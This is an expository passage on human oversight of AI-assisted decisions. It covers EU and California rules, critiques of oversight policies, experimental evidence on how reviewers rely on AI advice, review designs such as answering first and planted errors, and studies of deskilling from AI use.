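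Under the regulations' definition of that involvement, the reviewer must know how to interpret and use the output, must review and analyze it together with any other relevant information, and must have the authority to make or change the decision. This is more precise than Article 22, and an employer can use it as a checklist. A recruiter who sees only a candidate's ranking would not meet the definition, nor would one who reads the application but can't change the result.

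But the test covers only what the reviewer does and is allowed to do, not how much the score sways her. If a recruiter met all three conditions and still followed the ranking every time, the rules would probably not apply to her employer. An earlier draft would have covered this case, because it included technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision. The agency dropped that wording after businesses objected that the draft was too broad, so California abandoned roughly the idea that the European court had adopted in the SCHUFA case.

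### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies and found three approaches. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some required that officials keep the discretion to override the algorithm, and some required human input to be "meaningful", for example through training or explanations. He argued that all three assume people can judge an algorithm's output well and correct it when it is wrong, though the evidence suggests they mostly can't.

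Green's more important point is that an oversight policy makes a flawed system look safe enough to adopt when the reviewer can't do the job, since an agency can answer any complaint about errors or bias by saying that a human makes the final decision. The agency and the vendor get the benefits, and the official who makes that decision takes responsibility for the system's faults.

He proposed that institutions carry the burden of proof instead. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to show that using one is appropriate for the decision at all, and give evidence that its planned human oversight works. The agency could go ahead only if the public or its representatives reviewed this justification and approved it. Under such a rule, Australia's welfare agency, whose lawyers had already warned that income averaging was unlawful, would have had to defend the method openly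 before sending out debts.

*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar complaint about Article 14 but overstates it, claiming "there is no evidence that it actually works". The child-protection workers in Allegheny County followed wrong scores less often than correct ones, and some bail judges outperformed the algorithm they overrode. Green's proposal doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because if oversight works in some offices and fails in others, each agency has good reason to be made to test its own. The harder problems are that a proper test is expensive and slow. It needs many cases with known correct answers, and a useful system would help nobody while the agency collected them.

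The best reply to Green is that even a poor review duty gives people something to use in a legal challenge. The woman in the SCHUFA case could go to court because the GDPR gave her rights against an automated decision. Without a review duty, a bank could tell a rejected borrower that it had never promised a review. Once Article 26 applies, the borrower's lawyer will be able to ask who was responsible for oversight, what training that person had and what the logs contain.

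How much the records help depends on what they contain. Futurium's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on a European Commission discussion site, distinguishes recording that oversight occurred from showing what it looked like at a particular decision. Its example is a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital might need to show what she saw on the screen, which version of the model produced it and whether she could have intervened. A log entry with her name and the time would establish none of that. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also short, because someone who learns about a wrong decision a year later may find that the logs are gone.

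A legislature could adopt both rights of this kind and Green's proposal. The rights help individuals after a decision, but only if they know that something went wrong and have the energy to fight it. Testing beforehand also protects people who never complain.

On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors and its ethics group published a joint statement, which the Commission described as an unusual step, according to DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026). The abstract on the Ethics Advice Mechanism's official page, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, reports that the advisers believe traditional guard rails "no longer suffice". They would let lower-risk uses advance faster but want stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for AI that is high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse.

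They also recommend that Europe build the capacity to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies that develop them, and that it learn from failures and near misses. An overseer's successful overrides are near misses, so collecting them could show where a system goes wrong and whether anyone catches the errors. The statement is non-binding advice. It came less than four months after the Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties. In it, the advisers urge the EU not to compromise existing legislation and to enforce the AI Act effectively.

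### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, gives a name to Green's worry about the official at the end of the process. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. The human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly protect the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, even if the operator had little control over what happened.

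One of Elish's cases is the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve opened automatically, as it should have, but then stuck open, letting cooling water escape from the reactor. A light on the control panel went out when the system sent the signal to close the valve, and the operators took this to mean that the valve had closed. No instrument directly showed how much water covered the reactor core, and the reading the operators relied on suggested there was too much, so they cut back the emergency cooling. The valve stayed open for more than two hours, and part of the core melted.

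The presidential commission that investigated the accident named "inappropriate operator action" as the main factor that turned a minor incident into a serious accident. It also criticised the operators' training, the confusing procedures, the control room's design, and the industry's failure to pass on the lessons of a similar valve failure at another plant. Elish argues that when responsibility is spread across designers, managers and regulators, public accounts tend to reduce it to operator error.

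The Three Mile Island operators did make the wrong decision, and the concept doesn't excuse everyone close to a failure. A credit officer who has time, good information and a working override but never opens a file deserves some blame. The conditions set out by Sterz and colleagues help to separate the cases, because the operators had causal power but, unlike the credit officer, poor epistemic access.

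Better records could shift more blame onto human overseers. For remote biometric identification, Article 12 of the AI Act requires the system's logs to identify the people who verified each match. This is sensible, since investigators need to know who confirmed a false match. But the log needn't show who set the similarity threshold or decided how many alerts each officer should handle in an hour, so an investigator who starts from the log will look first at the two people who verified the match.

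The AI Act places its duties on providers and deployers, not on the individual overseer. Large companies that breach their duties face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Articles 14 and 26 do not stop a bank from disciplining an officer who confirmed a wrong refusal, although she could answer that the bank never gave her the support Article 26 requires.

Fines don't compensate the person who was harmed. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive that would have made it easier to sue over damage caused by AI, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. New EU product liability rules, which cover software put on the market after 9 December 2026, let people claim for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for being wrongly refused a loan. A borrower who was wrongly refused can seek compensation under the GDPR if the bank broke that law, but otherwise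 has to rely mostly on national law.

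## Review designs that have been tested

The AI Act requires people who can oversee a system effectively, but it doesn't say how they should review its output. Researchers have tested several arrangements, from making the reviewer answer first to highlighting the words the AI was unsure of. Each arrangement should be judged by whether the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. If the AI does better alone, adding a reviewer makes decisions slower and less accurate. Using the AI still saves time when the reviewer does better alone, but it makes the decisions less accurate.

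An organisation may still need a reviewer who fails this test, for example because the law requires one, but it should know how much she reduces accuracy.

### How often people and AI beat either one alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

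The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both by 0.46 where people outperformed the AI, but fell short of the AI by 0.54 where the AI outperformed people. In one set of experiments, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. With fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together only 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, human review will add less as AI systems overtake people at more tasks.

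The type of task also mattered. When people had to choose among fixed options, as in most oversight, the combination of person and AI did worse by 0.27. When they created something, such as a text or an image, it did better by 0.19. That gain rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. This may be because AI can fill in the routine parts around a person's idea in creative work, whereas in most of the decision experiments the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then chose between the two answers.

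Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers as of October 2026. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also measured the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.35, or by 0.20 without eight outlying experiments. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures, so some errors are likely. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, but the pattern matches their earlier, manual analysis.

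Combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task. This finding is exploratory, since such experiments may differ in other ways, but it is a reason to doubt that reviewers are most useful when they give a second opinion on every decision.

### Measuring a reviewer

Whether a reviewer and an AI together do better than the AI alone depends on what the reviewer does when they disagree. Researchers call it appropriate reliance when the reviewer accepts the AI's correct outputs and rejects its wrong ones. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure this, notes that trusting or distrusting a system is not enough, because the reviewer has to tell good advice from bad and act accordingly.

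To measure this, researchers ask her to answer alone, show her the AI's advice and let her answer again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives two rates, which it credits to Schemmer and colleagues:

**switching rate = wrong first answers she corrects ÷ wrong first answers that meet correct advice**

**keeping rate = correct first answers she keeps ÷ correct first answers that meet wrong advice**

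A perfect reviewer scores 100% on both. Suppose a credit officer judges 100 applications alone and gets 80 right, while the AI gets 90 right. They are both right on 72 files and both wrong on two. On 18 files only the AI is right, and on eight only the officer is. Three officers in this position could use the advice differently:

| | Officer A | Officer B | Officer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to correct advice | 12 of 18 (67%) | 16 of 18 (89%) | 15 of 18 (83%) |
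| Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | 2 of 8 (25%) | 1 of 8 (13%) | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| Final decisions that were right, out of 100 | 86 | 89 | 92 |

All three officers do better than the 80 they would get alone, but only Officer C beats the AI's 90. An officer improves on the AI only if she rejects more wrong recommendations than right ones. Officer C rejects five wrong and three right, while Officer A rejects two wrong and six right. Officer B catches fewer of the AI's errors than Officer A but is more accurate, because she follows the AI more often and it is usually right. So a design can raise accuracy while making people worse at catching the AI's errors.

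*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) lists simpler measures, including how often final decisions match the AI's and how often people switch after a disagreement. These measures can mislead. For example, Officers A and C both end up agreeing with the AI on 92 files, and both switch on 18 of their 26 disagreements. But Officer A's final decisions are correct on 54% of those 26 files, compared with 77% for Officer C.

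Neither rate covers files where the reviewer's first answer matches the AI's advice. This is because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, agreement doesn't show whether she relied on the AI. Someone still has to check those files for mistakes that she and the AI share.

### Answering first and other forced pauses

If seeing a score of 71 first distorts the officer's judgment, the obvious remedy is to have her decide before she sees it. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this remedy and two others with 199 online participants. The participants looked at photos of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a substitute. A simulated AI, right about 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations. Some participants saw these immediately, while others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see them.

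When the AI was wrong, people followed its choice of ingredient in 64% of answers if it was shown immediately, and in 48% if it was shown after a pause. The pause raised the share of correct choices from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% of the same questions right. The pauses therefore reversed a little under half of the drop in accuracy caused by the bad advice.

The pauses did not make people more accurate across all the meals. Participants chose the right ingredient 57% of the time with a pause and 56% without one, which suggests that they also rejected more good suggestions. A pause may still be worthwhile if accepting a bad suggestion does much more harm than rejecting a good one. The three kinds of pause didn't differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer answering first over a 30-second wait.

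Answering first was also not enough in a test with a language model. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) had 400 people answer hard logic questions from the American law school admission test alone, then showed them advice from GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Half of the advice was deliberately wrong. Participants got 36% right on their own and 46% after seeing the advice, still below the roughly 50% they would have got by following it every time.

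They also compared plain advice with three altered versions:

| Advice on the logic questions | Switched to correct advice | Resisted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 44% |
| With a reminder to verify it | 71% | 56% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% |
| With the answer implied but not stated | 58% | 63% |

(The last column also counts people whose own answer was wrong, since changing to another wrong answer would not have helped them.)

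Only the reminder raised both rates, and it was the only version that significantly improved the balance between them. It is also easy to add. But it made no clear difference to this balance in a second task, estimating how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Each participant also saw it only a few times, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a permanent warning.

Leaving the answer unstated made people more resistant to wrong advice but also slower. In the jar task, participants had to do the last step of the calculation themselves. Relative to the time they took on their first attempt, they spent nearly twice as long on the advice as people given plain advice did. They also made less use of good advice. Some probably decided the calculation wasn't worth the effort.

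Asking people questions about the AI's plan may work better than only making them wait. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people completed writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before judging the draft, some people answered questions about the plan's hidden assumptions, some considered what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The questions about assumptions reduced overreliance most, without adding to mental effort. Doing both seemed to bring no extra benefit and may have been counterproductive, so more questions are not necessarily safer.

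Forced pauses don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forced pauses failed to reduce the influence of AI recommendations on judgments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence. The pauses were least effective for people who don't enjoy demanding thought. In the meal experiment, such people did get better at finding the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but not at giving the complete answer.

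The main drawback of having reviewers answer first is that they do the whole job before the AI can help, so the bank saves none of their time. Answering first is easier to justify for a sample of files, or for decisions that could do serious harm, than for every routine loan.

### Explanations and displays of uncertainty

An explanation should help a reviewer notice bad reasoning, but it can also make bad advice more convincing. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Participants had photos, specifications and advice from GPT-5.1, a language model. The researchers chose the cars so that the advice matched the verdict of three car experts 75% of the time.

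People accepted correct advice 75% of the time with explanations and 70% of the time without them. They rejected wrong advice 38% of the time with explanations and 40% without, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations therefore improved decisions without making people noticeably better at finding errors.

Some participants also saw the separate verdicts the AI had reached from the photos and from the specifications. These participants accepted more of the correct advice but rejected only 36% of the wrong advice, down from 42%. They treated agreement between the verdicts as proof that the advice was right, although the researchers had made the AI equally accurate whether or not the verdicts agreed. In ordinary use, the AI probably is more accurate when its verdicts agree, so relying on agreement would be less of a mistake. More worryingly, disagreement didn't change people's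 decisions, though it should have prompted a closer look.

Participants who saw both the explanations and the separate verdicts got 67% of prices right, compared with 62% for those who saw neither. The AI alone would have got 75%. Across the experiment, people overrode the advice 30.5% of the time, and about two-thirds of those overrides replaced a right answer with a wrong one. Like Officer B, participants became more accurate mainly by following the AI more often.

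The 2024 meta-analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2026 meta-analysis that people gained more from generative AI, compared with working alone, when it gave explanations. The results may differ because, when the AI is better than the person, an explanation can raise her accuracy simply by persuading her to follow it.

Explanations seem to help people catch an AI's errors when they make checking its answer easier than doing the task. *AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only under that condition. A paragraph on why the applicant is a bad risk would leave the credit officer to do most of the checking herself. A link to the line in his bank statement showing a missed payment would let her check the claim in seconds. Similarly, *Enhancing Understanding of Language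 Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that people who used the underlying evidence tended to rely on the AI less, while those who used its explanations tended to rely on it more. But the correlation with explanations was weak, and people who already trusted the AI may have preferred to read them.

Showing uncertainty seems more promising, because it should differ between good and bad advice, but the results so far are disappointing. In the meal experiment, a confidence figure did no better than a plain explanation, and the 2024 meta-analysis found no significant benefit from showing confidence. In the experiment by Bo and colleagues, highlighting uncertain words made people more resistant to wrong advice, but they also seemed to use less of the good advice. On the logic questions, participants gained more confidence after using the advice badly than after using it well.

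Part of the problem may be that the highlighting marked words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A model can assign a low probability to a correct word because a synonym would fit equally well, and a high probability to the words of a false claim, so the highlighted words were not necessarily the ones to check.

### Planted errors

Airport security staff look for weapons that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use X-ray machines that insert images of guns, knives or bombs into scans of real bags. The screener soon learns whether she missed one, and her supervisor gets a record of how many she catches.

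A bank could do the same with AI recommendations by attaching wrong ones to files where it knows the right answer and mixing those files in with the officer's ordinary work. Anthropic's test with a dangerous command used this method to measure how well people checked. It did not show whether planting errors regularly would make them check better, and the case for that still rests mostly on the analogy with airports.

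Planting errors in the files should help somewhat. If the AI is wrong on one file in 200, an officer who handles 20 a day meets an error about every two weeks. Two planted errors a week would give her more practice and a reason to keep looking. They would also let the bank measure what share of errors she catches, which it could otherwise do only by redoing her work.

Planting errors takes time and can give misleading results. If an officer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, her true detection rate could be between about 46% and 74%. If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the measured rate will be too high. Officers may also resent being tricked, so a bank should tell them that it plants errors, though not where. It must also make sure no planted refusal reaches a customer.

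### Sending people only some of the cases

Another design gives people fewer files and more time for each. The system handles routine cases and sends a person the ones where it is uncertain or where a mistake would be expensive. Leaving aside the harm from wrong overrides, a review is worth doing when:

**chance of an error × chance of catching it × cost of the error > cost of the review**

If a decision has a 2% chance of containing an error that would cost €5,000, and a reviewer has a 60% chance of catching it, reviewing the decision saves an average of €60. A review that costs €10 is then worth doing. If the error would cost €200, the average saving is €2.40, so the same review is not worth doing.

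Selective review can also catch more errors in less time. Suppose 1,000 recommendations contain 20 errors, 14 of them among the 200 files the system marks as uncertain. A reviewer who spends ten minutes on each marked file and catches 60% of the errors in them finds about eight in 33 hours. If she spent five minutes on every file and caught 30% of the errors, she would find six in 83 hours. But selective review would miss the six errors in the files the system was confident about. It therefore also needs to include a random sample of the unmarked files, so that the bank can estimate how many errors they contain.

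The best evidence with real reviewers comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial, in which an AI risk score helped determine whether one or two radiologists read a mammogram. The AI also helped radiologists read the images, so the lighter workload and the extra cancers found may not be due solely to using the score to choose the number of radiologists.

Automated approval is already a form of selective review for AI agents, and researchers are trying to fit the selection to each user. In *Hedwig*, Shukla, Feng and Wang (2026) surveyed 21 experienced users of programming agents. Eleven wanted the agent to check in at key milestones, and two wanted it to check in only when something risky or unexpected happened. Their agent, Hedwig, learns when to ask from a programmer's past decisions. In a small test of 11 file changes, an AI judge decided that a cautious programmer should see four.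 Hedwig asked about all four and two others, while Claude Code with written rules asked about two of the four.

The test used simulated programmers, so it shows that software can pick out certain changes but not whether people will review them well. Hedwig also treated an approval rate of 90% or more as a sign that the programmer wanted fewer check-ins, although fatigue can also produce a rate that high.

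### Rotation and limits on workload

Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognize fatigue and building pauses into agents at important moments. They base these proposals on research into attention and automation but do not test them. Limits on workload could help, since Anthropic's testers caught fewer of the dangerous commands that appeared late in a session. But the testers also missed most of the early ones, so rotation can't replace a design that makes errors easier to find.

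Rotation also has a drawback, because a credit officer who has just taken over doesn't know the week's applicants and may miss what her colleague learned on the phone. Limiting how many files each officer reviews per hour is simpler, but the bank then has to hire more people or review fewer files.

### Why effective designs are unpopular

People often dislike designs that make them think. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. Participants in Bo and colleagues' experiment found the advice less helpful with any of the three alterations, including the reminder that improved their decisions. The writers in Ghosh and colleagues' experiment rated the "what if" questions more helpful than the questions about assumptions, which worked better.

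People don't always dislike these designs strongly. On a five-point scale, participants in the meal experiment rated their wish to use the system at 3.62 with a forced pause and 3.78 without one, a difference that could be due to chance. An unpopular design also doesn't necessarily work. Highlighting uncertain words got the worst ratings of the three alterations and did not clearly improve how people used the advice.

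Software companies that choose designs by customer satisfaction or speed will tend to drop useful friction. Employees will also skip an optional pause when they are busy, which is when they may need it most. A bank that wants such a design has to require it, allow time for it and judge it by the errors people catch. The bank will meet less resistance if it saves the demanding steps for files where a mistake would do real harm.

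### A review process for supplier invoices

Several of these designs can work together. Suppose a company's AI compares 1,000 supplier invoices a month with purchase orders and delivery notes, and recommends paying or holding each one. This is a good task for human review because a person can check the answer against documents in a few minutes. The process could run as follows:

1. The software sends a reviewer 140 invoices that are large, contain new bank details or have a low confidence score. It adds 50 chosen at random from the rest.
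2. A manager adds ten invoices with planted faults, such as a bill for 12 chairs when the delivery note lists ten. Each comes with a recommendation to pay, and the software blocks the payment whatever the reviewer decides.
3. The reviewer sees the documents and records "pay" or "hold" before the AI's recommendation appears. If the two differ, she decides again and names the document that settled it.
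4. Two reviewers share the work, in sessions of no more than an hour. At six minutes per invoice, it takes 20 hours a month.
5. Each quarter, a colleague who sees neither answer rechecks the 150 randomly chosen invoices.

The company looks at the figures every quarter, when the reviewers have handled 600 invoices, including 30 with planted faults. After nine months, the invented results look like this:

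| | First quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices approved | 564 of 600 (94%) | 583 of 600 (97%) |
| Planted faults caught in the first answer | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Planted faults still held after seeing the AI's advice | 24 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The reviewers' first answers caught less than half as many planted faults as before, which shows that they had largely stopped comparing the documents. The approval rate alone couldn't show this, because it could also have risen if the AI or the suppliers had improved. If the reviewers had still been checking but giving in to the AI, the second row would have stayed near 26 and only the third would have fallen. The manager should also make sure that the planted faults haven't become harder to spot.

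Gaube and colleagues think overseers should monitor performance against limits set in advance. The company could apply this by deciding at the start to act if reviewers catch fewer than 20 planted faults in their first answers in a quarter. It might then halve each reviewer's load or rotate the reviewers, and see whether the number recovers.

The colleague's recheck supplies correct answers for the random sample, so the company can also compare the accuracy of the AI alone, the reviewer's first answers and the final decisions. If the AI is wrong on 2% of these invoices, a quarter's sample contains only about three errors, so the company may need several years of samples to tell whether its reviewers improve on the AI.

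## How relying on AI affects skill and understanding

Planted errors and selective review help only if reviewers can recognize errors. They usually gain that ability by doing the work themselves, and they do less of that work once an AI system takes over.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes how automation can erode operators' skills in industrial plants and aircraft. Operators of an automated plant watch the process and take over if something goes wrong. When experienced operators adjust a process by hand, they bring it smoothly to the new level in a few moves, while beginners overshoot and have to correct themselves. This skill fades without use, so after years of watching, experienced operators may handle the controls like beginners. They may also be unable to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy adjustment. Automation removes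 the routine work that kept them in practice, but they still have to take over when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant normally.

Bainbridge also argued that people recall knowledge more quickly when they use it often, and that they come to understand a process by acting on it and seeing what happens. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on people who had once run them by hand, and that later operators would never have those skills. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most spending on operator training.

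Her argument covers several effects that need separate evidence. A person can lose a skill, never learn it, or misjudge how much they understand.

### Losing a skill

The best-known evidence of deskilling from AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors use a camera to search the large bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. The centers used the AI only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors, who had an average of almost 28 years' experience, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients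 after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was an observational study, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. In January 2022, Poland suspended its bowel screening program, and the centers used the spare capacity to see more patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, counting those with and without AI, up from 795 in the first. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but didn't know how long doctors had spent looking. Much of the fall also came from the five female doctors, whose detection rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 men's rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a change small enough to be due to chance.

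Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, a lower rate than before AI was introduced. Perhaps the doctors had become less careful both with and without AI, or perhaps the later patients had fewer adenomas.

Lack of practice is an unlikely explanation for the fall. The doctors did 648 examinations without AI in the second period, only about a fifth fewer than in the first, and people with decades of experience probably don't forget how to find adenomas in three months. If the AI did cause the fall, it more likely did so by making them look less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who are used to AI may be less motivated and focused without it. That would be closer to complacency than to deskilling, and might be easier to reverse.

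A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025), found no decline in doctors' ability to find adenomas without AI. It followed one center for three years, with AI in half of its examination units, and compared 2,356 examinations with AI to 2,356 without it, in similar patients. In examinations without AI, doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas got better at it, and the rest showed no significant change. The study covered 53 doctors, according to *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026). It wasn't randomized, and it left out examinations by novices, whose skills may be most at risk.

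The detection rate may also be a poor measure of skill. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about the Japanese study, points out that doctors found invasive cancer more than twice as often without AI as with it. One possible reason is that the AI distracts doctors with trivial growths. If so, a doctor could raise her detection rate by finding more tiny adenomas while missing dangerous ones. In the Polish study, the number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

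A much larger randomized study tested the benefits of AI but not what happens when doctors lose access to it. *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*, in GI & Hepatology News, reports that the study covered more than 334,000 colonoscopies at facilities for US veterans. The adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9% at the 42 facilities that received AI and fell from 51.8% to 51.1% at the 97 that didn't. Jason Dominitz, the study's first author, treats deskilling as an open question.

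Suppose using AI raises the detection rate by four percentage points when it is on, but leaves the rate six points lower than before when it is off, roughly the American gain and the Polish loss. Doctors would then find adenomas in more patients overall as long as the AI was on for more than 60% of examinations. The two figures come from very different settings, but they show why a hospital should consider how often its AI will be unavailable.

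### Never acquiring the skill

Experienced doctors learned to find adenomas before AI arrived, but many people now start using AI while they are still learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a library (a package of ready-made code) they had never used. Half could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, which would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

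The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others, according to Anthropic's summary. In the paper, the gap is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points rather than 17, but large either way. AI users finished about two minutes faster on average, a difference that could be due to chance, but four of the 26 people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

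The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails. People without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably taught them how to debug.

The trial was randomized, so chance is the main alternative explanation for the gap, and a gap also appeared in a pilot with 20 people. But the quiz came right after the tasks, so we can't tell which group would have known more after a month of using the library. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss with AI agents, because people who use a chatbot at least have to work out what to ask. A greater loss would support the claim that overseeing agents erodes the overseer's skills, but they didn't test for it.

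The pilots also show how hard it is to keep people from using AI. In the first two, between a quarter and a third of the participants who were supposed to work without it used it anyway. Shen and Tamkin then moved to a platform where they could record participants' screens.

Bastani and colleagues found a similar effect in a randomized trial with about 1,000 high-school students. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students with access to GPT-4 did 48% better on mathematics practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later exam that everyone took unaided. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have missed this. The sample was much larger than Shen and Tamkin's, but the students used a 2023 model and took the exam soon after practicing, so the trial can't show the effects of a whole school year with AI.

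### Misjudging one's understanding

People who wrongly think they have learned something are less likely to ask for help or study it again. In Bastani and colleagues' trial, the students who had used ordinary GPT-4 did worse on the exam but didn't think they had learned less.

Shen and Tamkin's programmers were more realistic about how much they had learned. Those with access to AI rated their own learning lower than the others did, and they had learned less. But they gave these ratings after the quiz, which may have shown them how much they didn't know. A better test would ask people to predict their scores before taking the quiz.

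The MIT study *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna and colleagues, 2025) got far more publicity than either trial. Its 54 participants wrote short essays with ChatGPT, a search engine or no tool, while electrodes on their heads recorded brain activity. The ChatGPT group showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions. After the first session, 15 of its 18 members could not correctly quote from the essay they had just written, compared with two of 18 in each of the other groups.

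People's brains are unsurprisingly less active in some ways when ChatGPT composes the sentences, and this doesn't show lasting harm. Only 18 people returned for a final session in which they switched between using ChatGPT and writing unaided, and the researchers released the study before peer review. The failure of many ChatGPT users to quote from their own essays is more informative, because it suggests that they barely took in what they had submitted. But the ChatGPT group also felt less ownership of their essays, so they were not simply mistaking ChatGPT's work for their own.

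### Asking for answers or for explanations

Cognitive offloading means handing part of a mental task to a tool. How much a person learns probably depends on which part she hands over. Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the programmers at work and found six ways of using the AI:

| What people did with the AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
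| Asked questions at first, then had it write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Had it repeatedly check and fix their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the last three averaged about 69%, roughly the same as people without AI. Asking only about concepts took just two and a half minutes longer than having the AI write everything. But the best score comes from only two people, and people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations might have learned more anyway.

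Bastani and colleagues provide stronger evidence, because they randomly assigned the kind of help students got. Some students used a version of GPT-4 instructed to give hints instead of the answer, which largely prevented the loss on the exam. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* cautions that trials like this assign which kind of chatbot people use, but not how they think. Such trials show that the chatbot's design matters, but not that it works by making students think harder.

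AI can also coach people while they do all of the work. In another randomized trial in the same paper, 968 people practiced empathic communication while an AI system assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most measures, which is a large gain.

Some of the benefit of a chatbot that asks questions may come from the questions rather than the chatbot. *Can AI-Assisted Inquiry Enhance Students' Decision-Making Skills in Socio-Scientific Issues?* (Gousopoulos, 2026) studied 270 secondary students learning to make decisions about climate change. One group used a chatbot that asked for evidence and raised counterarguments, another did the same investigation with printed questions, and a third had ordinary lessons. The chatbot group improved most, but the group with printed questions also did better than the group with ordinary lessons. Students who more often checked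 the chatbot's claims against the sources tended to improve more. The study assigned whole classes to each method, so differences between classes or teachers may explain part of the result.

Students seem to know that answers alone don't teach them much. *From Substitution to Scaffolding* (Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 49 essays by students at three Swiss schools. In 80% of them, the student linked relying on AI to thinking less, and about half described AI that would support their thinking, for example by asking questions. These are opinions, not measured effects, and students may still ask AI for answers when they are short of time.

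### Writing, calculators and maps

People have been moving mental work into tools for thousands of years. Writing reduced the need to memorize, calculators the need for mental arithmetic, and maps the need to remember routes. Few people would give these tools up. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) notes that such tools have often led people to reorganize and specialize their mental work without an overall decline.

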